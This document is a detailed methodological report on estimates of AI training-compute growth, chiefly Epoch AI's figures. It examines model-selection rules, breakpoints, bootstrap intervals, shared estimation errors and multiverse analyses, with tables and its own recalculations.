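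Diminishing returns are a weak explanation for a break in 2018. The curves that Lohn used flatten gradually, with no distinct change at that date, and they describe models from five years later. Lohn also cited the lengthening waits between OpenAI's GPT models (about 250, 500 and 1,000 days), but a longer wait does not imply slower growth if the next model is much larger. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 implies that compute grew 4.4x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, doubling every 5.6 months (own calculation).

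Later growth fits the overhang account better, because catching up with hardware should cause a single slowdown and then a steadier rate. According to Epoch AI, the training compute trend among the top five language models rose about 10,000-fold from 2020 to November 2026, or 5x a year (90% interval 4x to 6x). These figures cover only language models, but those had caught up with the rest of the frontier by about mid-2020. Growth has therefore not kept slowing since Lohn wrote, and rising costs have not yet held it back in the way Lohn expected.

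Lohn's other forecast, that nobody was likely to train a model large enough to continue the trend of the 2010s, has held up. A 10,000-fold increase takes less than four years at 11.5x a year, the rate OpenAI found in 2018, and nearly six years at 5x a year (own calculation).

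## One database, growth rates from 4x to 10x: the effect of which models are counted

The table gives eleven growth rates from Epoch AI's 2024 article, ranging from 3.7x to 10.9x a year, with doubling times calculated for this report. All the rates come from one database and nearly all from the same kind of log-linear fit, so most of the spread is due to which models were included in each fit. Periods without an end date run to May 2024.

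| Models | Period | Growth a year (90% interval) | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | from 2010 | 4.1x (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 (5.5 to 6.4) |
| Large-scale, by the 2022 rule | from 2010 | 3.7x (3.4 to 4.0) | 6.4 (6.0 to 6.8) |
| Frontier (top ten) | from 2010 | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 (4.8 to 5.2) |
| Frontier, after the break | from about 2018 | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 (5.2 to 6.5) |
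| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 (3.3 to 4.2) |
| Top ten language models, one line | from June 2017 | 10.0x (8.3 to 12.0) | 3.6 (3.3 to 3.9) |
| Top ten language models, after the break | from mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 (4.2 to 7.4) |
| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3x (2.5 to 10.2) | 5.0 (3.6 to 9.1) |
| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9x (3.8 to 6.1) | 5.2 (4.6 to 6.2) |
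| Meta's top models | from July 2015 | 7.1x (4.8 to 10.1) | 4.2 (3.6 to 5.3) |
| Five flagship GPT models | 2018 to 2023 | 10.9x (4.0 to 62.6) | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) |

Over five years, growth of 4.1x a year multiplies compute by about 1,200 and growth of 9.5x by about 77,000 (own calculation). Epoch AI labels the intervals for Meta and for recent language models inconsistently, sometimes as 90% and sometimes as 80%.

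### How the running top ten works

Epoch AI's frontier sample comes from a simple procedure:

1. Drop the models without a date or a compute estimate, and sort the rest by publication date.
2. For each model, count the earlier models that used more compute.
3. If there are nine or fewer, the model is a frontier model.
4. Keep it in the sample for good, even after later models push it out of the top ten.

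To enter the top ten, a model must use more compute than the tenth-largest model so far, a threshold that can rise but never fall. The first ten models qualify whatever their size. On Epoch AI's current list, with the count starting in 2010, the first 21 models all qualify, and the first one to miss the top ten appeared in October 2013 (own calculation, as are the other counts from this list below). One of the 21, a traffic-sign classifier from October 2011, ranked ninth out of ten even though it used about 55 times less compute than a language model published a year earlier. A few of the smallest models would drop out if systems from before 2010 also counted towards the top ten.

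The rule becomes much stricter as the database fills up:

| Publication date | Notable models with a compute estimate | Models that entered the top ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| 2013–2015 | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| 2016–2017 | 35 | 12 | 34% |
| 2018–2019 | 62 | 15 | 24% |
| 2023 | 64 | 10 | 16% |

Selecting models more strictly over time steepens the fitted line, as OpenAI's 2018 chart showed. The frontier sample starts with all notable models and ends with roughly the top sixth. If the scatter in log compute is bell-shaped, the average model in the top sixth is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average notable model. With the scatter in Epoch AI's notable-model fit, that is about 2.8 OOM. The fitted lines for frontier and notable models diverge by only 1.5 OOM between 2010 and May 2024 (own calculations). The stricter selection alone could therefore account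 for the whole difference between the growth rates of 5.3x and 4.1x, although this estimate is too high because the models of 2010 to 2012 scatter less than later ones.

The same effect may have contributed to the slowdown around 2018. Given the shares in the table, the frontier's lead over the average notable model would have grown by 1.1 standard deviations from 2010–2012 to 2016–2017, but only by about 0.4 from then until 2023 (own calculation). Frontier growth would therefore have slowed somewhat after 2017 even if the average notable model's compute had grown at a constant rate. Starting the fit in 2013 or later, while still counting older models towards the top ten, would remove the years with no real selection.

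### Changing N and changing the rule

Epoch AI's estimate of frontier growth barely changed when it counted the top five to top 20 models instead of the top ten (5.15x to 5.44x per year). But when it applied the 2022 study's Z-score rule to the same data, growth fell from 5.3x to 3.7x. On a log scale, changing the rule moved the slope more than six times as far as changing the number of top models did. Forecasts that start from the same model and grow at 5.3x and 3.7x per year differ by a factor of 6 after five years (own calculations).

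Varying N can't reveal a problem that all values of N share, and every version begins with a period in which all models qualify. On the current list, the first model to miss the cut dates from October 2011 with a top five and from December 2013 with a top 20 (own calculation). Every model in the top five is also in the top 20, so some similarity between the results is guaranteed.

The Z-score rule keeps a roughly constant share of the models from each period. If the scatter is also constant, the training compute of large-scale models should grow about as fast as that of notable models in general. The estimates are close, at 3.7x for large-scale models and 4.1x for notable models, and their intervals overlap.

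*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of selecting models to estimate a related trend, the cost of training. Three gave similar results. The fourth kept the 20% of models farthest above the overall trend and produced a flatter line. Cottier and colleagues call the floor it sets "artificially flat" and object that it excludes many early models. They prefer the top ten because a ranking needs only the largest models to be in the database, whereas a quantile or a distance from the trend also depends on how many small models the curators have collected.

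That argument is good for recent years, when ten models are a small part of the field. It is weaker for 2010 to 2012, because those early models are in the top-ten sample only because there were few others. For those years, the flatter trend may be closer to what the largest projects were doing.

A fixed threshold changes the result even more. *Historical Baseline* (2026), a set of preliminary, unsigned project notes, applies several selection rules to Epoch AI's notable models since 2018. The top ten grow 6.0x a year, doubling every 4.7 months, but models above 10²³ FLOP grow only 2.0x, doubling every 12 months. The top-ten rate is well above Epoch AI's own 4.2x for the same starting year. Still, the low figure for the fixed threshold is expected, since a constant cutoff reduced growth from 5x to 2.1x in the earlier example.

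### Language models catching up

Epoch AI had only 21 compute estimates for notable language models from before June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, so it started its language-model fits at that date. From then until May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year, more than twice as fast as that of notable models over the longer period from 2010. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth to catching up. It says language models started with far less compute than the largest systems, grew quickly as the field became popular, and slowed when they reached the frontier.

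Suppose the frontier grows 5x a year, and language models start 100 times below it, catch up in three years and then grow with it for another four. Language models would grow 23x a year in the first phase and 5x a year in the second. A straight line fitted to all seven years gives a growth rate of 9.1x a year (own calculation), which is close to Epoch AI's 10.0x for the top ten language models but doesn't match the growth rate in either phase.

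For these top ten, Epoch AI found a break in June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. In the kinked-line fit, compute grows 5.0x a year after the break. The evidence is more consistent than for the 2018 break among frontier models. The kink improves the BIC by 15 points over a straight line and reduces the cross-validation error by 18%, compared with 4% for the frontier. The later growth rate is less certain than the break. A fit with a jump in the same month has a BIC score 0.6 points better than the kinked line, and in it compute grows 6.7x a year afterwards (3.5x to 9.3x), doubling every 4.4 months. Over five years, growth at 6.7x a year leads to about four times as much compute as growth at 5.0x (own calculation).

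The low starting point is partly a result of the start date. Language models as a group did catch up with the frontier, but the largest had been there before. On Epoch AI's current list, language systems set the overall compute record in 2013, 2014 and 2016. The last of these, GNMT, appeared nine months before the fit begins. From the start of the fit to the end of 2017, the largest language model was Meta's translation system ConvS2S, which used less than a hundredth of GNMT's compute. Compute grew 21x a year from ConvS2S to GPT-3, doubling every 2.7 months, compared with every 7.9 months from GNMT to GPT-3 (own calculations).

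Catching up with the frontier also can't fully explain the 9.5x for notable language models, which include many small ones. Of the 26 on the current list from June 2017 to the end of 2018, 15 used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, while none from 2023 used so little (own calculations). Many of the 15 were recurrent networks, an older design, that set records on small collections of text such as WikiText-2. Part of the growth therefore reflects tiny models disappearing from the sample as researchers moved on to benchmarks that needed larger ones. This may be why Epoch AI found no convincing break in the wider group, where a straight line scores 10 points better on the BIC than a kinked one.

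An analyst who wants only frontier models can avoid the catch-up phase by changing the order of the filters. Epoch AI did this when it compared China with the rest of the world using January 2025 data. It first took the top ten models of any kind in each region, then kept the language and multimodal ones. This removed most language models from before 2020. On the current list, Google's BERT-Large (October 2018) ranks fourth among language models at its release but fourteenth among all models (own calculation).

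With this order, a single straight line from 2018 was enough to fit the 60 models from outside China. Their training compute grew 4.8x a year, doubling every 5.3 months. Counting only the largest model at any time lowered the estimate to 4.2x a year, doubling every 5.8 months. That change is larger than any Epoch AI found in its earlier test, which varied the number of top models counted from five to 20.

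Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses the opposite order. It selects language models first, then the top five among them, then only those from 2020 or later. Starting in 2020 removes most of the catch-up phase, so the order matters much less. By 2023 it would hardly have mattered, since all ten models that entered the overall top ten that year were language models (own calculation).

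### Companies and the GPT series

Epoch AI also applied the top-ten rule to the models of three companies separately. Growth was 5.3x at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta. Google DeepMind's sample includes the earlier work of Google Brain, DeepMind and Google Research.

A company publishes far fewer models than the whole field, so the top-ten rule excludes an even smaller share of them. On the current list, OpenAI has 18 notable models from August 2017 to May 2024, and all 18 were in its own top ten at release (own calculation). They include the speech recogniser Whisper, which used about 1/74 of GPT-3's compute. OpenAI's "top models" are therefore in effect all its notable models with a compute estimate. The resulting interval for its growth rate, 2.5x to 10.2x, is too wide to show whether OpenAI's training compute grew faster or slower than the field's.

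Restricting the sample to OpenAI's flagship models makes the estimate even more uncertain. Epoch AI found growth of 10.9x a year for five GPT models, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x, and called the trend "incredibly noisy". The five are presumably GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A line fitted to the current compute figures for these models gives 11.8x a year, or 6.8x without GPT-1 (own calculations).

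The bootstrap interval is wide because five models allow only 126 different resamples, and about a third of random draws leave out GPT-1. Other draws contain mostly the first three models, over which compute grew about 130x a year (own calculations). Epoch AI added that a slowing trend would fit the series better, and considered the larger sample of OpenAI models more representative.

Later models confirmed that the series was a poor guide. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got more out of extra training on a smaller model after the main run. If GPT-5 used at most as much compute as GPT-4.5, adding both to the five models lowers the estimate from 11.8x to 7.8x or less (own calculation). Companies choose model names for commercial reasons, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean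 a larger training run.

The fit to twelve hand-picked frontier models in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) is fragile in the same way. The paper finds growth of 3.51x a year, doubling every 6.6 months, and warns that the low value for BERT-Large pulls the slope down. Epoch AI's rule would have excluded BERT-Large, which ranked fourteenth. Choosing models by a written rule still involves judgement, but it prevents one doubtful choice from deciding the result.

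### Whether the estimates confirm each other

Epoch AI summarised its results as growth of 4x to 5x a year, and one reason it gave was that several derivations produced this range. These derivations share many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data. GPT-4 is in nine of the eleven samples in the first table, all except those for Google DeepMind and Meta. Its compute figure comes from secondhand reports, and an error in it would move all nine estimates in the same direction.

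The full samples also have a large overlap, since about 96 of the 333 notable models with compute estimates were frontier models. If frontier models scattered around the trend like other models, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the two estimated slopes (own calculation). The agreement between growth rates for recent frontier models and recent top language models is even less informative, because by 2023 these were practically the same models.

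Some of the agreement also comes from how Epoch AI chose among its results. The frontier rate since 2010 is 5.3x, slightly outside the range, and the rate after 2018 is inside it. For recent language models, the kinked line gives 5.0x, and the line with a jump, which fits almost as well, gives 6.7x. Epoch AI had reasons for setting aside the high figures for notable language models and the GPT series, but it arrived at them after it had the results, and it might not have scrutinized a low figure as closely.

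The three company samples are the closest thing to independent evidence, since they have almost no models in common. Weighting them by their precision gives a combined rate of 5.4x a year, with a 90% interval from 4.5x to 6.6x, or doubling times from 5.5 to 4.4 months (own calculation). The differences between the companies are no larger than chance would produce. The combined estimate favors a rate of around 5x over one of around 4x, but two-thirds of the weight falls on Google DeepMind, and the three fits start in different years. The companies also don't make their decisions independently. They compete with each other and depend on similar advances in chips, so a boom in AI investment would have raised all three growth rates.

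## What a bootstrap interval covers and what it leaves out

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in notable models' training compute, 3.7x to 4.6x a year, is fairly narrow. After five years its two ends differ by a factor of about 3 (own calculation), but many published growth rates are further apart than the ends of this interval. The interval describes how much the slope would vary if the same process had randomly produced a different set of 333 models. It leaves out errors that many compute estimates share, links between models, models missing from the database, and the analyst's choice of specification.

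### Checking the interval against the standard error

The standard-error formula gives nearly the same interval as the bootstrap if the cross-validation error of 3.27 is in squared orders of magnitude (OOM). Epoch AI doesn't state the unit, but squared OOM would imply a scatter of 1.8 OOM. If the dates have a spread of 3.2 to 3.6 years, which is plausible for a list that starts in 2010 and has more entries in recent years, the lower limit is 3.7x and the upper limit is 4.6x or 4.7x (own calculation).

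The two intervals would not agree if the error were in natural logarithms. The scatter would be only 0.8 OOM, and the published interval would require dates with a standard deviation of 1.4 years, far too little for a list covering fourteen years (own calculation). The frontier models lead to the same conclusion.

The interval applies to the trend line and gives little information about individual models. Notable models scatter around the line by 1.8 OOM, so 90% of them lie within a factor of about 900 of it if the scatter is bell-shaped. Frontier models scatter by only 0.7 OOM, so the interval for their growth rate is a third narrower on the log scale, even though there are less than a third as many of them (own calculations).

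### How the published designs differ

The table shows each interval converted to the 90% level, assuming that the slopes have a bell-shaped distribution. The conversions and the number of models in the third row are this report's own.

| Analysis | Models | Resamples | Published growth a year | Interval at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2010–2022 | 98 | 1,000, with random errors added | 4.4x (3.8x to 5.3x, 95%) | 3.9x to 5.1x |
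| Epoch AI, notable models | 333 | 1,000 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x, 90%) | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Epoch AI, frontier models | 96 | 1,000 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x, 90%) | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Epoch AI, frontier since 2018 | 63 | 500 | 4.2x (3.7x to 4.6x, 80%) | 3.6x to 4.8x |
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | 47 | none, standard error | 4.8x (4.5x to 5.1x, 95%) | 4.6x to 5.0x |

The second and fourth rows list the same interval, but one is a 90% interval and the other is an 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

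The number of resamples hardly matters. Hesterberg separates variation due to the original sample from variation added by resampling. With 1,000 resamples, the variation from resampling moves the upper limit of 4.6x by about 0.02x (own calculation). More resamples would reduce this, but they can't make up for a small sample of models.

The third and fifth rows use the same database and nearly the same period, yet each central estimate lies outside the other's interval. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* used only compute figures that Epoch AI labels "confident". This excludes GPT-4, whose figure is "speculative". Both intervals may be correct for their own samples.

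The same paper also screened its fits by precision, keeping the 158 of 298 AI data series that had an R² of at least 0.5 and an interval narrower than twice the doubling time. Training compute would have passed easily, but such screening makes a published set of trends look more regular than the underlying data.

### Comparing two trends inside each resample

The fourth row comes from Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018 into the number of chips, the training time and the speed of each chip. Multiplying the three growth rates gives about 3.6x a year (own calculation), less than the 4.17x for compute itself.

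Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because each trend was fitted to a different subset of the models. For models with all three figures, it multiplied the figures and then fitted a trend to the product. The product grew 4.27x a year (80% interval 3.58x to 4.93x), doubling every 5.7 months.

To compare the growth rates of 4.27x and 4.17x, Epoch AI calculated the difference between the two slopes in each resample. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.7. Treating the two estimates as independent would have made it almost twice as wide (own calculation), because a resample with an unusually steep trend in one series tends to have a steep trend in the other. For growth rates from overlapping samples, calculating the difference this way is better than checking whether their intervals overlap.

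The result is still weak evidence that the two rates are equal. A difference of 0.7 would more than double the predicted compute after five years (own calculation). The two series also aren't independent measurements, because Epoch AI calculates many compute figures from the same hardware details.

The analysis also has one interval that is clearly too narrow. Speed per chip grew 1.41x a year from 2018, with an 80% interval from 1.36x to 1.48x. Starting in 2017 raised the rate to 1.6x, outside even a 95% interval (own calculation). The interval leaves out the effect of the start year because every resample starts in 2018.

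A bootstrap can also give intervals for quantities that depend on several trends. Epoch AI projected when growth in training time would reach a limit by finding where two fitted lines meet, and recalculated the date in each resample. The central estimate was March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. The interval extends further after the central estimate than before it because the lines meet much later if their slopes are similar.

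### Independent errors in the compute estimates

The random factor between ½ and 2 that Sevilla and colleagues applied to each compute estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17 orders of magnitude (OOM). Because the variances of independent errors add, this factor increases a scatter of 1.81 OOM to √(1.81² + 0.17²) ≈ 1.82 OOM, which widens the interval by about half a percent.

The next table shows the effect of larger errors. For our calculations, we treated each of Epoch AI's confidence labels as a 90% range with bell-shaped errors and applied one label at a time to all models.

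| Error in every estimate | Standard deviation (OOM) | Wider interval, notable models | Wider interval, frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random factor between ½ and 2 | 0.17 | 0.5% | 3% |
| "Confident", within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | 1% | 8% |
| "Likely", within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | 6% | 30% |
| "Speculative", within a factor of 31 | 0.91 | 12% | 60% |

Even these percentages are too high for most purposes. The recorded figures already contain their estimation errors, which add to the observed scatter. An ordinary bootstrap therefore covers independent errors without adjustment, and adding more noise counts them twice. In the 2022 study, the added errors are so small that the double counting makes almost no difference.

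### Shared errors

Errors that change over time in the same direction for many models are more serious. Suppose compute grows 5x a year, and the estimates are correct at the start of a four-year window but drift steadily to a third of the true values by the end. The fitted growth rate is then only 3.8x a year, a doubling every 6.2 months. If the estimates instead drift up to three times the true values, the fitted rate is 6.6x a year, a doubling every 4.4 months. Over fourteen years, the same total drift changes the growth rate by only 8%, to 4.6x or 5.4x a year (own calculations).

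An error that drifts steadily over time does not widen the bootstrap interval, because it changes the slope of the fitted line but not the models' distances from it. Adding more models with the same error narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

Assumptions about hardware utilisation could cause errors in compute estimates to drift over time. Among 22 frontier models with known utilisation, it rose about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0x to 1.2x. If an analyst assumed constant utilisation for all models, true growth of 5x a year would appear as 4.5x (own calculation). Epoch AI estimates unreported utilisation from comparable models of a similar date, which should prevent most of this error.

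The assumed number format can cause a sudden shift in compute estimates. Chips perform more operations per second with less precise numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI says the unknown format could change the compute figure by a factor of four. For some chips, Epoch AI assumes the less precise 16-bit format only if the model appeared after 22 June 2017. If developers switched earlier or later, many estimates from just before the apparent break in the frontier trend would be wrong together.

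Compute figures inferred from test scores can also be too high if the reference models are older, because newer models need less compute to reach the same scores. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, comparing a new model's scores with those of models two years older would make the inferred compute about seven times too high (own calculation). Epoch AI reduced this error in its estimates for leading models from 2024 by using only reference models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.

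A bootstrap can cover errors shared across models if it adjusts all the affected models together. In each resample, an analyst could draw one utilisation trend and one correction for inferred figures, then apply them to every model that depends on them. The interval would then depend on how much drift the analyst considers plausible, but omitting this step amounts to assuming no drift.

### Models from the same family or company

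A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of models, such as model families, rather than individual models. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reviews the related formula-based methods, which allow any pattern of dependence within a group but assume that different groups are independent.

For groups of equal size, the variance of the slope rises by roughly this factor:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ · r

Here m is the number of models per group, ρ is the correlation between their distances from the line, and r is the correlation between their dates. Models in the same family are usually released at about the same time, so r is close to 1. A company publishes models over many years, so r is much lower when models are grouped by company. A company that always trains models ten times above the trend therefore has little effect on the slope.

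Ho and colleagues encountered this problem in their data on language models. They limited the main analysis to three models per paper and found that compute requirements halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. In an alternative analysis, they estimated the correlation between models from the same paper at about 0.45 and allowed for it directly. This gave a halving time of 8.1 months, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.8. The second interval is about 10% wider than the first in months, but almost 80% wider in halvings per year (own calculation).

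If all notable models came in families of three with the same correlation, the interval for their compute growth would widen from 3.7x–4.6x to about 3.5x–4.9x (own calculation). This probably overstates the effect of families, since many notable models are the only member of their family in the database. Epoch AI's analysis of growth since 2018 excludes models fine-tuned from a base model, which removes the most obvious duplicates.

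Grouping by company is harder because there are few large developers. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that 42 groups are enough for reliable results, or perhaps 20 if they are equally large. Unequal sizes reduce the effective number of groups. For example, if one company has 24 frontier models, three have 8 each and twelve have one each, the effective number of companies is below five by a simple measure based on squared group sizes (own calculation).

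Grouping the models by publication year would capture some influences that all companies share, such as an investment boom, but there are only 15 groups from 2010 to 2024.

### Rebuilding the list, and models outside it

For frontier models, an analyst can apply the top-ten rule once and resample the models it selects, or resample the whole database and reapply the rule each time. In its analysis of growth since 2018, Epoch AI describes selecting the 63 models first. Selecting them first leaves out uncertainty about which models belong on the list.

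A bootstrap resample contains on average only about 63% of the original models, because some are drawn more than once. If the analyst rebuilds the top-ten list from each resample and counts each model only once, the list reaches down to about sixteenth place in the full database (own calculation). This should hardly change the central estimate, since Epoch AI found similar growth for the top five and the top 20. Rebuilding the list matters more for record-setting models, because the absence of one model can turn several others into records.

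Neither method can add a model that the database lacks. Sevilla and colleagues argue that adding little-cited, mostly small models evenly across all years would lower the trend line without changing its slope, but the gaps are unlikely to be even. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet its notability criteria or be publicly documented, and more models fall into this group as the frontier advances.

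A modest number of missing models could change the estimated growth rate. Adding 30 small models from mid-2023, each trained with 1/100 of the compute on the trend line, would lower the rate for notable models from 4.1x to 3.7x, the bottom of the published interval (own calculation). Adding undisclosed large models would raise it.

### Specification curves

A bootstrap repeats one analysis on different samples, while a multiverse analysis repeats it with different reasonable choices. According to *IPMAN* (2026), Steegen and colleagues introduced the term "multiverse analysis" in 2016 for analyses of all the datasets that result from reasonable ways of processing the same data. The results can be presented as a specification curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues proposed. To make one, according to *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), the analyst defines the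 set of reasonable specifications, sorts their estimates from lowest to highest and shows which choices produced each one.

Researchers disagree about whether to draw a conclusion from the curve as a whole. Simonsohn and colleagues test all specifications jointly, while many others use the results only to see which choices matter. *IPMAN* favours the second approach and cites a review in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses focused on the overall distribution of estimates.

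The informal project notes in *Historical Baseline* show why the overall distribution can mislead. They contain seven fits to Epoch AI's notable models:

| Period | Models included | Growth a year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | At least 10²³ FLOP | 2.0x | 12.0 |
| All years | Epoch AI's frontier label | 2.1x | 11.6 |
| All years | All | 2.1x | 11.1 |
| All years | Top ten | 2.1x | 10.9 |
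| From 2018 | Top ten | 6.0x | 4.7 |
| From 2018 | All | 6.3x | 4.5 |
| From 2018 | Each organisation's largest model of the year | 6.4x | 4.5 |

The median, 2.1x, is a poor estimate of recent growth because three of the fits mix recent decades with the slow growth before 2010, and a fourth uses a fixed threshold that flattens the line. Without these four fits, the range is only 6.0x to 6.4x. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) similarly traces one well-known case of unstable results in social science to specifications that the analysts had no good reason to include.

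The agreement among the remaining three suggests that, within this dataset, the starting year matters more than the choice among those three selection rules. The 6x figure could still be wrong, because all three share a database, a starting year and any drift in the compute estimates.

Most published checks on training compute change one choice at a time, such as the number of top models or the starting year, so they can miss combinations that matter. For example, an analyst who fitted only straight lines would have missed the effect of excluding the two AlphaGo models.

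*TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, tests its own measure of progress by changing one assumption at a time and refitting the trend to 1,000 random draws for each change. It searches for the break date again in every draw unless the check fixes that date. The same design, extended to vary several choices together, would work for training compute.

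### Averaging across curves

If several specifications are defensible, the simplest way to combine them into one estimate is to pool their bootstrap results. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 specifications by cross-validation. Pooling the ten best gave a halving time of 7.8 months, close to the 8.4 months of their preferred specification. But the 95% interval widened by about two-thirds (own calculation), from 4.5–14.3 months to 1.5–17.6 months, so much of the uncertainty lay in the choice of specification.

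Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to curves that fit better. A common approximation makes each curve's weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2). For the frontier models without AlphaGo, this gives the kinked line 70% of the weight, the line with a jump 30% and the straight line almost none. The variance of the combined estimate is the weighted average of the variances of the curves' individual estimates, plus the variance between those estimates.

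The averaged estimate of growth after the break is 4.4x a year, a doubling every 5.7 months, with a 90% interval from 3.5x to 5.4x. The kinked line alone gave an interval from 3.6x to 4.9x. Including the two AlphaGo models changes the average to 4.3x and the interval to 3.5x to 5.3x (own calculations). Averaging therefore makes the estimate much less sensitive to these two models, which had lowered the kinked-line estimate from 4.2x to 3.3x.

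The weights depend on the assumption that successive models deviate from the trend independently. If those deviations were strongly correlated, the straight line would regain some weight and the average would rise. BIC also can't compare specifications fitted to different data, so it can't determine how much weight to give estimates from the top ten, all notable models or language models alone.

Weighting scenarios requires judgement. When Epoch AI projected how long the fast growth in compute could last, it combined three scenarios with weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, based on its own best guesses, and provided a notebook in which readers could enter different weights. For its projections of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, it instead plotted a conservative and an aggressive scenario alongside the median projection. The shaded 80% intervals cover only inputs that don't vary between scenarios,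 so readers can see that uncertainty separately from the differences between scenarios.

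## Short windows: what can be said about growth since 2020

In its 2024 update, Epoch AI fitted a separate line to the notable models published after the 2022 study, from February 2022 to May 2024. Training compute for these models grew 4.4x a year (doubling every 5.6 months), with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x (doubling every 20.5 to 3.4 months). Epoch AI took this as a sign that the trend had held. But the interval runs from the growth rate before 2010 to slightly above the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, so the result is also consistent with a return to either rate.

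The interval is wide mainly because the models' dates are close together. On the log scale, it is nine times as wide as the interval for all notable models since 2010. The narrower spread of dates accounts for a factor of about five, and the smaller number of models for a factor of 1.8. The interval implies a standard error of 0.27 OOM a year, which the standard-error formula gives for about 105 models with a scatter of 1.8 OOM around the line and a spread of dates of 0.65 years. If growth had really dropped from 4.1x to 2x a year, the drop would have been detectable in a sample like this only about 30% of the time (own calculations).

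Even shorter windows can produce absurd growth rates. When Epoch AI let the trend for notable language models jump at a breakpoint, the best-fitting date was November 2022, which left only 18 months of data after it. Over those months, compute appeared to grow 71x a year, doubling every two months, with an interval from 3.9x to 9,773x. A single straight line with no break had a better BIC score, by 12 points.

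Comparing one year with the next is no more reliable. On Epoch AI's list of notable models, median training compute rose 44-fold from 2023 to 2024, but only 1.3-fold from 2024 to 2025. By contrast, the compute used in the largest run of each year fell slightly from 2023 to 2024, then rose 13-fold from 2024 to 2025 (own calculations).

The jump in the median came mostly from a change in the mix of models. On the same list, 24 of the 64 models from 2023 used less than 10²² FLOP, but only 4 of the 54 models from 2024 did (own calculation). Small models often qualify as notable through citations, which take years to accumulate, so some from 2024 may still be missing. If so, the list overstates the typical compute of recent models, and a line fitted to all notable models is too steep. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's regression estimate for notable models rose from 4.1x a year in the 2024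 version to 4.7x in the later one.

### Where the current 5x comes from

The current headline figure of 5x a year since 2020 covers only frontier language models, so it excludes small models. Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 gives the figure without an interval, the number of models or the last model included. The 90% interval of 4x to 6x (doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months) comes from Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary.

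The closest documented fit appears in a mid-2025 preview of Epoch AI's article on training durations. It covers 42 language models, each among the top five by compute at release. The fit gives growth of 4.8x a year (interval 4.1x to 5.6x), or a doubling every 5.3 months, with an R² of 0.91. A published Epoch AI page uses the same top-five rule but reports only the growth in training time.

Applying the rule to the list of notable models reproduces this fit. It selects 42 models, from Google's Meena in January 2020 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Their fitted growth rate is 4.8x a year, with an R² of 0.91. The standard-error formula gives an interval from 4.2x to 5.5x at 90% and from 4.1x to 5.6x at 95% (own calculations). The published interval, labelled 90%, may therefore be a 95% one or come from a bootstrap, but the difference is too small to matter much.

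The dashboard's 5x could be this 4.8x, rounded. Its statement that the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold also suggests that the data end in 2025. At 5x a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years, so a line that starts in January 2020 reaches it around September 2025. By November 2026, the date of the dashboard, the line would have risen about 60,000-fold. If the 10,000-fold increase had taken until then, growth would have been 3.8x a year (a doubling every 6.2 months), a rate below Epoch AI's interval (own calculations).

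The list of notable models ends in September 2025, and the mid-2026 summary still names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. A lack of usable compute estimates for newer models is a more likely reason than slow data entry, since Epoch AI says it generally adds major models within two weeks of release. "Since 2020" therefore covers about five and a half years of data, with little or no information about 2026.

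### Moving the start and the end

Epoch AI tested samples beginning in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found similar growth in each. No one has published the same test for later starting years, but it can be run on the 42 reconstructed models. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

| First year | Models | Growth a year (90% interval) | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42 | 4.8x (4.2x to 5.5x) | 5.3 |
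| 2021 | 37 | 5.1x (4.4x to 6.0x) | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 27 | 4.9x (3.8x to 6.3x) | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 21 | 5.6x (3.5x to 8.9x) | 4.8 |

The estimated growth rate is nearly the same whether the window starts in 2020, 2021 or 2022. That is reassuring, although the samples overlap heavily and all end with the same models. Starting the window in 2023 gives a higher estimate, but its interval is so wide that the difference is only weak evidence of faster growth.

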